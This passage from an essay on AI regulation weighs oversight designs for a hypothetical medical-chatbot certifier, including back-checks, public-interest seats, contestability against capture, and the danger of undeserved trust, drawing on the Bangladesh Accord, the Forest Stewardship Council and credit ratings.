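| Right of complaint | Bangladesh Accord, New York's hiring audits | Both, weakly | Garment workers used the system and it resolved cases; most test calls to New York's hotline went astray |

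"Neither" means these examples contain no good evidence for the design, not that they show it fails. A levy, for instance, may be needed to pay for back-checks even if it does nothing for confidence by itself.

Back-checks are the only design in the table with reasonable evidence of both kinds, but the evidence on confidence comes from investors, who follow company accounts closely and lose money if they are wrong. Most patients would never read a report on Larkfield's certifier, though they might hear from a doctor or a newspaper that somebody had repeated the tests and got a different answer.

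The designs that look most democratic have weaker evidence behind them, partly because they are harder to test. A researcher can assign auditors to factories at random, but cannot easily give half of a country's regulators a lay majority. A state with several AI oversight panels could come close to such an experiment by giving the public seats on some panels and comparing how often back-checks later overturned the decisions of panels with and without them.

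### Can the public's representatives be captured too?

A patients' group with a seat on the certifier's board could lose its independence without taking a bribe. It might accept donations from Larkfield, or its director might hope for a job there. A small charity that spends years in meetings with the same engineers may also come to share their view of the problem, as auditors seem to when they return to the same factory.

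Ayres and Braithwaite accept that public-interest groups can be captured and corrupted. They propose making a group's seat contestable rather than adding another watchdog, which could itself be captured. Rival groups could compete for the seat, and a group's members could vote out leaders who become too close to the company. Contestability requires several groups that understand the subject and can see what the current holder agreed to. Garment workers had established unions, but people harmed by a chatbot may not know that others like them exist.

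Admitting more groups can also make an oversight body harder for a company to win over, but it can slow decisions. In the simplest version of their proposal, Ayres and Braithwaite would give one group the seat, because many competing voices could delay urgent decisions. A company would then have only one group to win over. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its members into social, environmental and economic chambers and balances their votes. A company would have to win support in more than one chamber, although disagreements between chambers could slow the council down.

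A group's right to act on its own is harder to neutralise than a seat on a board, where it can be outvoted. Unions on the RSC's board can be outvoted 12 to 6 on every decision. Under the original Accord, they could take a brand to arbitration without the agreement of the brands on the committee. An AI law could similarly let any recognised patients' or consumers' group demand a back-check of a certificate, up to a fixed number each year. A captured group might never demand one, but it could not stop other groups from doing so.

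### Can people trust an overseer too much?

Investors' faith in credit ratings before 2008 shows how much damage undeserved confidence can do. A trusted seal brings a bad product more customers. Suppose 100,000 people with emergencies ask Larkfield's chatbot for advice each year, and it misses one emergency in a hundred, when the legal limit is one in a thousand. It would miss 1,000 emergencies a year. If a respected certificate doubled the number of users, the chatbot would miss 2,000, and some of the additional 1,000 people would otherwise have called an ambulance.

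Participation and openness can make this worse if they raise confidence without improving the tests. A board that includes patients, holds public meetings and has a friendly website costs less than a set of 5,000 test cases. A certifier short of money might reasonably conclude that the board would do more for its reputation.

A high trust score is therefore a poor target for an AI overseer. Knowing whether trust responds to performance would be more useful. A supervisor could test this by publishing the results of its back-checks and seeing whether hospitals stop recommending chatbots passed by the worst certifier. If hospitals keep recommending them, they either have not seen the results or do not care about them, and the certifier has little reason to improve.
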